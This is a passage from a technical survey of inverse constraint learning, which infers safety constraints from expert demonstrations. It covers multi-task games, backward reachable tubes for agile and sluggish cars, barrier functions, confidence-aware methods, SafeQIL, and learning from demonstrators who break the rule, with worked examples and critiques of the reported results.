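Kim and colleagues assume that tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. They prove that, with enough tasks, policies trained under the learned constraint come close to the experts in both reward and true cost, on average over new tasks.

For a million candidate costs, the proof requires about 3,500 tasks to be 95% confident that the learned constraint permits the expert's own policy in at least 95% of new tasks. This number is pessimistic. A candidate that excludes the expert in more than 5% of tasks survives K demonstrated tasks with probability at most 0.95ᴷ, so about 330 tasks are enough to make it unlikely that any such candidate among the million survives.

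The guarantee is weaker for safety. With an error of ε = 0.05 per step and runs of 1,000 steps, the true cost may exceed the experts' by 150, plus a term that shrinks over the rounds. For comparison, a policy that broke the rule at every step might have a cost of 1,000. The bound also limits only the average cost over tasks, so a policy may be dangerous in one task if it is safer than the expert in others.

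The theorem assumes only that the experts meet the true limit on average, but the algorithm discards every candidate constraint that any single demonstrating expert violates. If one expert exceeds the true limit, the algorithm discards the true constraint too.

### Results with a walking robot and a maze

The experiments used the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. One rule capped its speed at 0.75, and another kept it on one side of a sloping line. The learner was given the linear form of each rule and the quantities it involved. With 20 demonstrations and ten rounds, its error was 0.006 for the speed limit and 0.000 for the slope of the line.

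Kim and colleagues also tested an adapted version of the 2018 method by Chou and colleagues. Its errors were 0.246 and 0.311, and on the line task its policy had a true cost 1,958 higher than the expert's. However, the adaptation removed the parts that made the original method sound. Sampling whole paths is impractical when runs last 1,000 steps and states have 30 dimensions, so Kim and colleagues collected the higher-reward paths by reinforcement learning and replaced the integer program with a regression. The comparison is mostly evidence for repeating the game, because after one round their own method had an error of 0.249 on the speed limit, about the same as the adapted method's.

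They then added random noise to the experts' actions. The learner no longer recovered the exact limits, but its policies earned higher rewards than the noisy experts and were just as safe.

The effect of varied tasks is clearest in the maze. It has 100 cells, 36 of which are walls that the robot can pass through for a penalty. Each of the ten tasks has its goal in a different cell of the rightmost column. The counts below come from the maps that Kim and colleagues published.

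| Training data for the constraint | Permitted cells wrongly forbidden (of 64) | Goals in forbidden cells (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| one task | 15 | 7 |
| ten tasks, average of ten separate networks | 16 | 6 |
| ten tasks, maximum of ten separate networks | 33 | 10 |
| ten tasks, one network trained on all | 0 | 0 |

Every method found all 36 wall cells, so the methods differ only in which other cells they forbade. The maximum does worst because it forbids a cell if any one of the ten networks does, and each network tends to forbid cells that only the other experts visited. The minimum, which Kim and colleagues did not report, would probably have done much better because it forbids a cell only if all ten networks do, which is close to what joint training achieves.

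### States from which failure is inevitable

The robot in the maze passes its demonstrations and its constraint on to robots that move in the same way. Qadri and colleagues ask what happens when they don't. They distinguish two sets:

- the failure set, which contains the states where the failure has happened, such as a car touching a wall;
- the backward reachable tube, which contains every state from which no choice of controls can prevent failure in the worst case.

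The tube includes the failure set. It also includes the state of a car that is 30 metres from a wall, moving at 20 metres per second, and able to brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared. The car has not hit anything yet, but it needs 40 metres to stop.

Their lemma is that a policy that never enters the failure set never enters the tube either, since any run that enters the tube ends in failure. The converse holds because the tube contains the failure set. The two sets therefore permit exactly the same policies on the demonstrator's machine, and safe demonstrations there cannot show which set the expert meant to avoid.

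The theorem is that an ideal learner returns the tube, and needs only one round of the game to do so. The proof has three steps:

1. In the first round there is no constraint yet, so the entropy bonus makes the policy player visit every state with some probability.
2. The best score for separating the policy from the expert is c(s) = log(ρ(s)/ρE(s)), where ρ(s) and ρE(s) measure how often the policy and the expert are in state s.
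3. The expert is never in the tube, so the score there is infinite. If the expert visits every state outside the tube, the score is finite everywhere else.

The condition in step 3 is hard to meet. An expert with a single task will rarely visit every safe state, even with an entropy bonus. With several tasks, the experts only need to cover the safe states collectively, because the proof uses the sum of their visits.

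If the policy spends 2% of its time in some state and the experts spend 4%, the score is log 0.5, or −0.7. If the experts spend only 0.01% of their time there, the score is 5.3. A state that experts rarely enter may not appear in a small dataset at all, in which case it gets the same infinite score as a state from which nobody could escape. Sparse data can make an ideal learner too cautious, but it can't make a state from which nobody could escape look safe. With exact scores, the learner permits only the states that experts visited, as the grid method of Chou and colleagues does. A neural network doesn't have this protection because it also assigns scores to the states in between.

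If gusts of wind can push a car, the tube contains every state from which the strongest gusts would force a crash. Demonstrators who drove only in light winds may have passed through some of these states without crashing, and the learner would then permit those states.

### An agile car and a sluggish one

Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated car that must avoid a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car's state is its position and heading. It moves forward at 0.6 on its own, and the driver can change this speed by up to 1.5 in the agile version and 0.7 in the sluggish one. The same limits apply to how fast each version can turn. A disturbance can push the car at up to 0.6 in each of two directions.

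When the obstacle is straight ahead, the agile car can escape a direct push of 0.6 because it can reverse at 0.9. The sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1, so the push carries it into the obstacle unless it can turn away in time.

For each version, the researchers collected demonstrations of about 200 tasks with different starts and goals, and ran the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues. The network gave every state a score between −1 and 1, and they counted states scoring above 0.6 as forbidden. They computed the true tubes in the standard way, by solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 points.

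The agile car's tube extended little beyond the obstacle, and the sluggish car's was visibly larger. The learned constraints resembled the tubes in both cases; accuracy scores were averaged over three seeds. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space that the experts seldom reached. More tasks would have helped, but the team stopped at about 200 because each one requires training a full reinforcement-learning model inside the game.

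Three seeds and one simple vehicle are modest evidence, and the 0.6 cutoff affects how large the learned set appears. The result is still useful because it explains that earlier studies seemed to recover the failure set because they mostly used agile robots, for which the two sets nearly coincide.

The finding is also useful in practice because engineers need the tube to design safe controllers, and they normally have to know the failure set before they can compute it. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The car's grid has 8 million points, but a quadrotor with six state variables would need 64 trillion at the same resolution.

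### Two ways to use a learned constraint

The stopping distance of a car is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a its deceleration. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, and one that brakes at 10 needs 20. Suppose both cars drive towards the same wall, and each car's demonstrations cover all its safe states. The learner infers from the first car that being closer than 40 metres to the wall at this speed is forbidden, and from the second that 20 metres is enough.

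A car can use such a set in two ways. With a next-step check, it tests only whether its next action leads directly into the forbidden set. When planning ahead, it looks for a whole course of action, here a complete stop, that stays out of the set throughout. The table shows where a car travelling at 20 metres per second has to start braking if it goes as far as the learned set permits.

| Demonstrator brakes at | New car brakes at | With a next-step check | With planning ahead |
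|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 20 m | 20 m |
| 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 40 m | 40 m |
| 5 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 40 m, twice what it needs | 40 m, twice what it needs |
| 10 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 20 m, and it hits the wall at 14 m/s | 40 m |

For a car with the demonstrator's brakes, the next-step check is enough, because from any state outside its own tube, a car has at least one action that keeps it outside. Learning the tube helps because a next-step check against the wall alone would detect the danger only moments before impact.

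In the third row, the better car has to be as cautious as the worse one, no matter how it uses the set. If the better car is already 30 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, a planner will find no permitted action, although the car could easily stop.

The last row is dangerous because the learned set permits the sluggish car to be at 30 metres, where it can no longer stop in time. It does so because the agile demonstrators could still stop from there. By the time the check intervenes, the car has only half the distance it needs. Planning ahead avoids the crash because the planner computes that, from 30 metres, the sluggish car would enter the forbidden set however hard it braked.

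Qadri and colleagues analyse only planning ahead. They conclude that transfer from a perfectly agile car is harmless, because that car's tube is the failure set and the new car's planner adds its own stopping distance. For transfer from a moderately agile car to a sluggish one, they predict too much caution. This prediction doesn't follow from their assumption that the sluggish car's tube contains the moderately agile car's tube. From any state outside its own tube, the sluggish car can stay outside that tube indefinitely, so it can also stay outside the smaller one. Planning with the smaller tube therefore forbids exactly the states in the sluggish car's own tube, which is why the last row gives no more than 40 metres.

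More generally, planning ahead with a complete tube from any car is safe, because every tube contains the failure set. It is over-cautious only where the demonstrator's tube contains states from which the new car could still avoid failure.

### When the model of the new car is wrong

When the planner looks ahead, safety depends on its model of the new car. If the model uses a deceleration of 10 and the real brakes manage only 5, the plan fails as badly as the next-step check. *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) reports that such mismatches make inferred constraints unreliable and can lead to unsafe movements. Its method uses an opponent policy to represent errors in the dynamics. The learner looks for a policy that stays safe against this opponent and adjusts the constraint until such policies match the demonstrations.

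In their 2025 comparison of constraints and reward corrections, Yue and colleagues prove that a learned hard constraint stays effective in a new environment, but only for actions that break the rule in both. Their lemma doesn't cover failing to brake at 40 metres, which is fatal in the sluggish car but harmless in the agile one.

The bound on the reward that a transferred constraint may lose is the larger of two terms. One is proportional to d² sin² θ, where d is the error in the learned cost and θ is an angle that measures how different the two environments' dynamics are. The proof assumes that every policy visits each permitted state with some minimum frequency, but few efficient drivers would do this.

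The experiments used four grid worlds. In the new version of each, the chance of a random move rose from 5% to 10%, and the reward for reaching the goal rose from 1 to between 2 and 15. Agents with the learned constraint stayed out of the forbidden cells, while agents with a reward correction entered them. This is good evidence about changes in reward but weaker evidence about changes in dynamics, because an agent on a grid has no momentum and can turn back at almost any point.

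The 2018 method of Chou and colleagues avoids this problem because it takes the demonstrator's dynamics as given and requires only that each path that does better than the demonstration on the task objective enter the failure set somewhere. The failure set is therefore always one of the hypotheses consistent with the demonstrations, so the guaranteed unsafe region can't include states outside the failure set from which failure is merely unavoidable.

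### Combining constraints from several machines

Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the failure set itself by collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. If one car can't avoid failure from a given state but another can, that state can't itself be a failure.

How much this helps depends on the cars. With the two cars in the braking example, the intersection is the agile car's set, so the sluggish car's demonstrations add nothing. A third car that braked at 40 metres per second squared would reduce the forbidden distance to 5 metres, and no real brakes would reduce it to zero. Cars with different strengths are more informative because, if one brakes well and another swerves well, they remove different states near an obstacle from the intersection.

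The intersection also corrects some errors caused by thin coverage, because a safe state needs to be visited by only one of the cars. But if any one learned constraint wrongly permits a state, the intersection does too. The intersection approximates the failure set, so it is suitable for planning ahead but not for next-step checks.

As an alternative, Qadri and colleagues mention restricting the constraint to features unrelated to the dynamics. If it can depend on the distance to the wall but not on speed, careful drivers of either car will eventually drive right up to the wall, so only contact remains forbidden. CoCoRL similarly puts limits on features, and these limits carry over to traffic with different drivers.

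### Barrier functions trained on learned labels

For a machine that moves like the demonstrator's, the tube is just what a safety filter needs. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use it to train a control barrier function. This is a function B of the state that is zero or more in a set where the system can remain. The filter requires that

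dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may therefore fall quickly when it is large, but not at all when it reaches zero. Suppose B is the distance to an obstacle in metres, α(B) = B, and the robot can change its velocity at once. It may then approach at 3 metres per second from 3 metres away, but at only half a metre per second from half a metre away. At each moment, the filter picks the action closest to what an ordinary controller wants, among those that meet the condition.

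For a car with real brakes, distance alone won't do, since B must also reflect the speed. A network can learn B from examples of safe and unsafe states, but someone has to label them. Yang and Sibai get the labels from demonstrations:

1. Run the ordinary controller in simulation, and label the states it visits with the current learned constraint.
2. Train the barrier network on these labels.
3. Run the controller again with the barrier as a filter.
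4. Retrain the constraint to separate these runs from the experts', and repeat.

A faster version trains the barrier only once, at the end. Until then, the filter tries a grid of possible actions, rules out those that lead into the forbidden set at the next step, and picks the remaining one closest to the controller's choice.

The table gives the percentage of runs with the faster version that ended in collision and the percentage that reached the goal. ROCBF is an earlier method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. The last column gives results for a barrier trained with the true labels.

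| System | ROCBF | Labels from demonstrations | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop at once | 0.0, 9.8 | 0.0, 80.6 | 0.0, 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0, 95.0 | 0.2, 99.8 | 0.6, 99.4 |
| Car at fixed speed | 69.3, 6.4 | 1.8, 97.6 | 0.3, 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0, 0.0 | 17.1, 77.2 | 1.5, 98.0 |

The learned labels are nearly as good as the true ones for the pendulum and the car, but the quadrotor crashed about eleven times as often with the learned labels. Retraining the barrier in every round reduced the quadrotor's collisions to 9.3%.

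Yang and Sibai also tested the quadrotor with the next-step check alone. It collided in 32.1% of runs with a coarse grid of actions and in 24.2% with a finer one, which took about seven times as long to compute as the barrier filter. No version collided with the robot that can stop at once, because its tube is the obstacle itself and doesn't depend on a stopping distance.

Here too, the labels depended on which states the demonstrations covered. The first robot's experts drove mostly near the obstacle, so the learned constraint forbade even the open space farther away. The learner also forbids safe states if an expert departs from the ordinary controller for reasons unrelated to safety, because it labels the states the expert avoids as forbidden.

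The results also depend heavily on the cutoff score above which a state counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai used 0.6 for the first robot and the quadrotor, 0.4 for the car and 0.3 for the pendulum, and they recommend searching for a good value on validation data. Safe demonstrations can reveal that a cutoff forbids too much, because the experts' own states then count as unsafe, but checking whether it forbids too little requires a simulator in which failure is already defined.

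## Neural cost functions with a chosen confidence level

Yang and Sibai had to search for a good cutoff because a network's danger score has no fixed meaning. A score of 0.6 may mean a high risk on one robot and a low risk on another. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (CA-ICRL) lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%, instead of a cutoff. It aims to return a constraint that, with at least that probability, is at least as strict as the true one.

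CA-ICRL belongs to a family of methods that look for the constraint under which the demonstrations are most likely.

### The most likely constraint

The method of Scobee and Sastry rests on a formula for how probable each run is. If R(ξ) is the total reward of a run ξ and C is a candidate constraint, then:

P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if C permits ξ, and 0 otherwise

Here Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all runs that C permits. The likelihood of a set of demonstrations is the product of their probabilities. Forbidding a run that was not demonstrated makes Z(C) smaller and so raises this likelihood.

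In the earlier example of a robot with four routes, the expert always took the hall (worth 9) and never the kitchen (10), the study (9.5) or the garden (6). The algorithm forbids the most probable unused route first.

| Forbidden so far | Probability of taking the hall | Improvement in fit |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 18% | |
| kitchen | 37% | 0.70 |
| kitchen and study | 95% | 0.94 |
| kitchen, study and garden | 100% | 0.05 |

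The last column shows the drop in KL divergence, which measures how much the predicted runs differ from the demonstrated ones. Scobee and Sastry stop when the drop is at or below their threshold of 0.1. The algorithm therefore leaves the garden permitted, and if the garden is forbidden, the estimate is looser than the true constraints.

The algorithm's single best guess is the same for ten demonstrations as for a hundred, because KL divergence depends only on the proportion of demonstrations that take each route. But a hundred demonstrations that avoid the garden are stronger evidence that it is forbidden. If the garden were permitted, the assumed demonstrator would go through it in about 5% of runs, so the probability of avoiding it every time would be 62% over ten runs and only 0.8% over a hundred.

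In a test, sixteen volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot cells. The algorithm detected the obstacle but marked some of the obstacle's cells as permitted and three free cells as forbidden. A lower threshold would have covered more of the obstacle at the risk of forbidding more free cells.

### From a list of constraints to a neural network

Adding constraints one at a time is impractical when states and actions are continuous. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train a network ζ(s, a) instead, whose output lies between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). The feasibility of a whole run is the product of the outputs for its steps. Training alternates between two steps:

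1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected value of 1 − ζ close to zero.
2. Raise ζ on the demonstrated runs and lower it on the policy's runs.

The second step follows from the likelihood formula, because the policy's runs serve as a sample of the runs that make up Z. The alternation resembles the multi-task game of Kim and colleagues, but with a single task. Liu and colleagues note that the two kinds of update conflict in states that both the policy and the demonstrators visit, which can lead the network to misclassify safe states.

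Anwar and colleagues add a penalty on low values of ζ to keep the network from forbidding everything outside the demonstrations. This helps when the constraint is transferred to another robot. They learned a position limit from the simulated four-legged Ant and applied it to a simple point robot and to an Ant with two disabled legs. Both received about as much reward as an expert. Constraints from two comparison methods were so restrictive that the robots broke no rules but received less reward than robots trained without any constraint.

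The same penalty is a reason to expect the estimates to be too loose where the demonstrations give little evidence. The output also doesn't show whether a ζ of 0.9 is based on hundreds of demonstrations or only two.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced VICRL, a method that learns a probability distribution over the feasibility of each action in each state. According to the CA-ICRL paper, however, such methods end up using the mean of the distribution, which carries no level of confidence.

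### A lower quantile instead of the mean

In CA-ICRL, the feasibility φ of a run represents the fraction of people who would judge the run safe. Since φ is unknown, the method models it with a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, α₁ and α₂, act as counts, with α₁ − 1 measuring the evidence that the run is feasible and α₂ − 1 the evidence that it isn't.

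For a confidence level λ, the method replaces φ with φ\*, the 1 − λ quantile of its distribution, which φ reaches or exceeds with probability λ. If there is no evidence against the run, α₂ = 1 and the probability that φ lies below x is x^α₁, so φ\* = 0.1^(1/α₁) at 90% confidence.

| α₁ | Evidence for the run | Mean | φ\* at 70% confidence | φ\* at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
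| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 49 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

If the cost of a run is 1 minus its feasibility, a run with one similar demonstration has a cost of 0.33 when the learner uses the mean and 0.68 when it uses the 90% quantile. With 49 similar demonstrations, the two costs are nearly equal. Using the 90% quantile therefore steers the policy away from poorly supported runs, and the constraint relaxes as evidence accumulates. A low confidence level can make the estimate less cautious than the mean, as it does at 30% confidence and α₁ = 10, where φ\* is 0.96.

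In one setting, this calculation is ordinary statistics. Suppose nine people, chosen at random, watch a recording of a run and all judge it safe. If every value of φ was equally plausible beforehand, there is a 90% probability that at least 79% of the population would agree with them. Without that assumption, the standard 90% lower confidence bound on that share is 77%.

CA-ICRL has no judgements of the run itself to count, so its network compares the run with each demonstration and outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, which serve as fractional votes for and against. The network learns how much a demonstration should count in favour of a run that only resembles it.

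### The training loop and the test for more demonstrations

Each round of training has three steps:

1. Train a policy to earn a high reward while keeping its expected cost, computed from φ\*, below a small limit.
2. Adjust the network to raise φ\* on the demonstrated runs and lower it on the policy's runs.
3. Recompute φ\* at the chosen confidence level.

The Beta quantile has no general formula, so the algorithm uses a lookup table and estimates slopes with finite differences. It also compares every run of the policy with every demonstration, which makes it slower than earlier methods.

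To check whether there are enough demonstrations, the user sets a target reward. If the trained policy misses it, the user collects more demonstrations and trains again. In tests on a two-legged robot at 80% confidence, the reward rose as the number of demonstrations went from 100 to 200 to 300, and the final violation rate was below 20% each time. Higher targets required more demonstrations, but using up to 20,000 brought only a small improvement over 300.

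This procedure checks the reward but not the constraint. It can't detect a constraint that is too loose, because a looser constraint makes the target reward easier to reach. It can also lead to requests for demonstrations that won't help, because the true constraint may make the target reward impossible to reach.

### Violation rates on robots and highways

The experiments used five simulated robots, with random disturbances added to their motion, and a driving simulator built from recorded German highway traffic. Each experiment was repeated 50 times. At 70% confidence, the violation rate (the share of runs that break the true rule) fell below 30% during training for every robot except the Biased Pendulum, a cart that balances a pole and earns higher rewards on the side where the forbidden zone lies. CA-ICRL had fewer violations and higher rewards than four baselines in most comparisons,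 including those on the highway.

CA-ICRL's own violation rates appear only as curves. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives exact figures for the same four baselines, but tests them without the disturbances to the robots. The penalty method in the table adapts imitation learning by subtracting a learned penalty from the reward instead of imposing a constraint.

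| Environment | True rule | Penalty method | Binary classifier | Anwar and colleagues | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | position at least −3 | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | position at least −3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Biased Pendulum | position at least −0.015 | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | position at least −3 | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | position at most 0.5 | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
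| Highway, speed | at most 40 m/s | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, distance | at least 20 m | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

The penalty method's low rates often came at a price. On Walker, for example, it earned 28 points of reward to VICRL's 93.

The CA-ICRL paper also varies the confidence level on Walker, using 150 demonstrations. Raising the level from 30% to 90% makes the method more cautious, reducing both violations and reward. The researchers found that 70% to 80% gave the best balance.

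### Does 90% confidence mean 90%?

If a 90% confidence level is calibrated, at least nine in ten constraints learned at that level are as strict as the true one or stricter. The paper does not report the most direct test of this, which would be to choose a known constraint, draw many new sets of demonstrations, learn a constraint from each, and count how many of the learned constraints permit something the known one forbids.

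It relies mainly on violation rates, and treats a rate below 30% as confirmation of 70% confidence. But a violation rate measures how often the policy breaks the true constraint, while the confidence level is the probability that a learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one. Suppose every learned constraint permits some unsafe behavior, and the policy behaves unsafely in one run out of ten. The 10% violation rate would seem to confirm 90% confidence, although none of the learned constraints is as strict as the true one.

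A rate below 30% is also weak evidence because methods without a confidence setting often achieve it. The penalty method does so in five of the seven environments in the table. The Biased Pendulum result is more informative because CA-ICRL's rate stayed above 30% there. The stated confidence was still 70%, so a user could not have told from it that the method had failed.

An appendix reports a calibration test on 500 simulated runs for each robot, half of them feasible. The test groups the runs by the feasibility score the network assigns them and measures the gap between that score and the share of correct classifications in each group. CA-ICRL had a smaller average error than VICRL on four robots and about the same on the Biased Pendulum. This is useful evidence that the network ranks and scores runs sensibly, but it doesn't support the claim about strictness, because a deliberately cautious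 estimate should do badly on this measure. For example, if runs with a score of 0.79 are feasible 91% of the time, the caution counts as an error of 0.12.

A further reason for doubt is that CA-ICRL adjusts the Beta distribution until its quantile explains the demonstrations well, rather than deriving it from a prior and the data by Bayes' rule. If the best-fitting value of φ\* for some run is 0.95, the network can produce it at 50% confidence with α₁ = 13.5 and at 90% confidence with α₁ = 45. A user who asked for more confidence would then get the same constraint. The main safeguard is that each demonstration can add at most 1 to α₁. With nine demonstrations, φ\* can't exceed 0.79 at 90% confidence, but with 150 it can reach 0.98. The violation rate on Walker did change with the confidence level, which suggests that the network doesn't fully cancel the user's setting.

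Even with the right distribution, the 90% confidence level applies to each run separately. If the method has an independent 10% chance of overrating each of 20 runs, it has only a 12% chance of overrating none of them. A policy that searches for high rewards will tend to find the overrated runs, much as planners found the few wrong permissions in PlanMiner's models.

Another difficulty is that the rules in the test environments are hard limits, so the true feasibility of a run is either 0 or 1. A Beta quantile is always above 0, so φ\* overstates the feasibility of every forbidden run at any confidence level. Whether the policy avoids such a run depends on how small the limit on expected cost is. The user still has to choose that limit, which works much like the cutoff the confidence level was meant to replace.

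The confidence level therefore holds only within the fitted model, if at all. The paper acknowledges that the method assumes infallible experts and a known reward, and can't guarantee that a policy will obey the true constraint.

N-SAM\* and CoCoRL guarantee safety for any set of exact demonstrations, provided their assumptions hold. CA-ICRL's claim also requires the network to infer correctly from the demonstrations, so even perfect demonstrators don't guarantee it. Safe demonstrations alone aren't enough to check the network's inference, just as they weren't enough to check whether Yang and Sibai's cutoff forbade too little.

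### SafeQIL and the value of unfamiliar states

When a run's feasibility is the product of the feasibilities of its steps, one step with low feasibility can make the whole run's feasibility low. Even if each step has a feasibility of 0.99, a run of 1,000 steps has a feasibility of only 0.00004. Papadopoulos and Vouros argue that this makes agents too conservative and gives them no reason to return to safety after a misstep. Their method, SafeQIL, evaluates each step separately and returns only a policy for the demonstrated task, not a constraint.

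SafeQIL modifies Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each action, meaning the total reward it can expect from then on. A second network estimates the probability φ(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations. If r is the task's reward, each step counts as:

φ(s) · r + (1 − φ(s)) · log φ(s)

With r = 2, a step is worth 1.79 in a familiar state (φ = 0.9), 0.65 in a doubtful one (φ = 0.5) and −4.54 in a very unfamiliar one (φ = 0.01). An agent that has strayed into unfamiliar states can therefore do better by heading back towards familiar ones.

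SafeQIL also caps the value of actions in unfamiliar states. It finds the most similar demonstrated state and penalises any estimate above the value of the demonstrator's action there. If that action has a value of 10, an estimate of 15 incurs a penalty of 25, weighted by how unfamiliar the state is, and an estimate of 8 incurs none.

Papadopoulos and Vouros prove a version of this cap for the case where every state is either definitely familiar or definitely unfamiliar. They acknowledge that the result may fail when familiarity is a probability, as it is in the algorithm, so training aims for the cap but does not guarantee it. The proof also assumes that no policy can earn more from a demonstrated state than the demonstrator did. If the demonstrator was inefficient, this assumption would be false and the cap would be too low.

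In the experiments, people used a keyboard to give 40 demonstrations of each of four simulated tasks, with no violations. The table gives the average reward and safety cost per run, and lower costs are better. SAC-GAIL rewards an agent for resembling the demonstrators, and SAC is ordinary reinforcement learning without constraints.

| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL | SAC | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
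| Reach a goal among hazards | 5.3, cost 34 | 21.9, cost 63 | 7.2, cost 45 | 27.5, cost 49 | 11.4, cost 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 27.1, cost 29 | 26.3, cost 5 | 11.9, cost 34 | 58.8, cost 392 | 24.3, cost 0 |
| Press buttons with a car | −3.8, cost 70 | −14.1, cost 35 | 0.1, cost 98 | 19.5, cost 299 | 14.1, cost 0 |
| Push a box with a car | −0.6, cost 57 | −9.1, cost 56 | 0.8, cost 88 | 1.5, cost 245 | 7.5, cost 0 |

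SafeQIL cut the cost by 30% to 93% compared with SAC, and its cost was lower than that of Anwar and colleagues' method on every task. But its reward was 54% to 141% lower than SAC's (a loss above 100% means that the reward became negative). On the first task, it reduced the cost by 30% and the reward by 81%. VICRL was safer than SafeQIL on the circling task and earned nearly as much reward. On the pushing task, SAC-GAIL gained more safety than SafeQIL for each unit of reward lost.

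No method came close to the people, who had no violations and earned more than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks. Some differences between methods are uncertain because each method had only three training runs. For example, SafeQIL's cost on the button-pressing task averaged 70, with a standard deviation of 73.

Papadopoulos and Vouros tuned the settings of all the methods to improve the balance between reward and true cost. Someone who really didn't know the constraint couldn't do this, because they wouldn't know the true cost either. The comparison also left out CA-ICRL, so it is unclear whether a confidence setting would have given a better balance.

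On the first task, removing SafeQIL's penalty for unfamiliar states raised the cost from 34 to 45, more than removing any other part did. Removing the cap lowered the average cost to 29, but the results varied much more between training runs. The penalty seems to provide most of the safety, while the cap mainly makes the results more consistent.

More demonstrations didn't reliably help. With 40, 80, 160 and 320 demonstrations, SafeQIL's cost was 34, 30, 34 and 44 on the first task and 57, 58, 100 and 77 on the pushing task. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the demonstrators changed their strategies between recording sessions, so similar states were paired with conflicting actions. The decline isn't uniform, since 160 demonstrations doubled the reward of 40 on the first task at the same cost. By contrast, adding demonstrations that obey the constraints never shrinks a guaranteed safe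 region.

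## Demonstrators who break the rule or have different aims

A single violation can permanently add unsafe behavior to a guaranteed safe region. Suppose 99 drivers stay below 48 km/h on a road with a limit of 50, and one drives at 70. A learner that assumes every driver obeyed the limit certifies all speeds up to 70 as safe, and no later demonstration can undo this.

Collecting more data makes the problem worse. If one driver in a hundred speeds, a sample of 10 drivers includes a speeder about 10% of the time, a sample of 100 about 63% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 almost always.

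### Discarding the fastest drivers

Suppose the learner knows that at most m demonstrators broke the rule. A candidate limit is then a consistent hypothesis if at most m recorded speeds exceed it. The lowest such limit is the (m + 1)th highest recorded speed, so that speed is guaranteed safe. At least m + 1 drivers went that fast or faster, and at most m of them were speeding, so at least one of them was driving within the limit.

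With m = 1, the learner ignores the driver at 70 and certifies speeds up to just under 48, the speed of the next fastest driver. No safe learner could permit higher speeds, because the true limit might be exactly that speed.

Discarding the m highest speeds reduces coverage whenever fewer than m drivers were speeding. If all n drivers were lawful, the next lawful driver exceeds the certified speed with probability (m + 1)/(n + 1). With 99 demonstrations, this is 1% for m = 0, 5% for m = 4 and 10% for m = 9. For a box, the learner must discard m values at every face. In six dimensions with 99 demonstrations, raising m from 0 to 4 increases the bound on rejected tasks from 12% to 60%.

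The learner can't determine m from the demonstrations. The hundred speeds fit either a limit of 48 with one speeder or a limit of 70 with none, and the gap between 48 and 70 could come from a speeder or from a lawful driver in a hurry. If m is too low, the guarantee fails. For example, with two speeders at 65 and 70 and m = 1, the learner certifies 65, which is over the limit.

Sometimes the learner knows the rate of violations instead of the number. If each driver independently speeds with probability 1%, then m = 3 is enough for 100 drivers with probability 98%, and m = 15 is enough for 1,000 drivers with probability 95%. The guarantee holds only with some probability, and m has to grow with the sample. A learner that assumes a rate of 5% when the true rate is 1% always discards roughly the fastest 5%, and more data does not recover the permitted speeds it loses.

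### The same repair for convex safe sets

The argument extends to several quantities at once. Suppose the true safe set is convex and includes its boundary, and at most m demonstrations lie outside it. Then a point is guaranteed to be safe if every half-space that contains it also contains at least m + 1 demonstrations.

To see why, suppose such a point were forbidden. Since the safe set is convex, some half-space contains the point but no part of the safe set. Every demonstration in that half-space is therefore a violation, so the half-space contains at most m demonstrations, which contradicts the condition.

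The condition is also necessary. If some half-space contains the point and at most m demonstrations, the true safe set could be the convex hull of the remaining demonstrations, which excludes the point.

An equivalent test is to delete each possible group of m demonstrations in turn and keep only the points that always stay inside the hull of the rest. A point's Tukey depth is the smallest number of data points in any half-space that contains it. If each demonstration is a run with many states, the learner must count runs, not states, because one violating run can put hundreds of states outside the safe set.

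The guaranteed safe region can shrink severely when there are few demonstrations. With m = 1 and five demonstrations at the corners of a regular pentagon, it shrinks to the small pentagon enclosed by the diagonals, which has about 15% of the original area. With four demonstrations at the corners of a square, only the centre remains, and with three at the corners of a triangle, the region is empty. In d dimensions, the region can be empty unless there are more than m(d + 1) demonstrations.

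In CoCoRL, each demonstrator contributes one point in the space of feature expectations. With ten features, the safe region can be empty if the learner has to allow for one unsafe demonstrator in eleven.

The test for safety is simpler on a grid because it cannot use convexity. A cell is guaranteed safe once m + 1 different demonstrators have visited it.

### What violations do to learned cost functions

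Violations also cause errors in methods that return a best guess without certifying it. In Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, if even one demonstration enters a forbidden state, the algorithm can never infer that the state is forbidden, because a constraint forbidding it would give that demonstration a probability of zero.

The neural version by Anwar and colleagues is less brittle because its two opposing updates cancel when the demonstrators and the current policy take a step equally often. So if the demonstrators sometimes do something forbidden, we should expect the trained policy to do it about as often.

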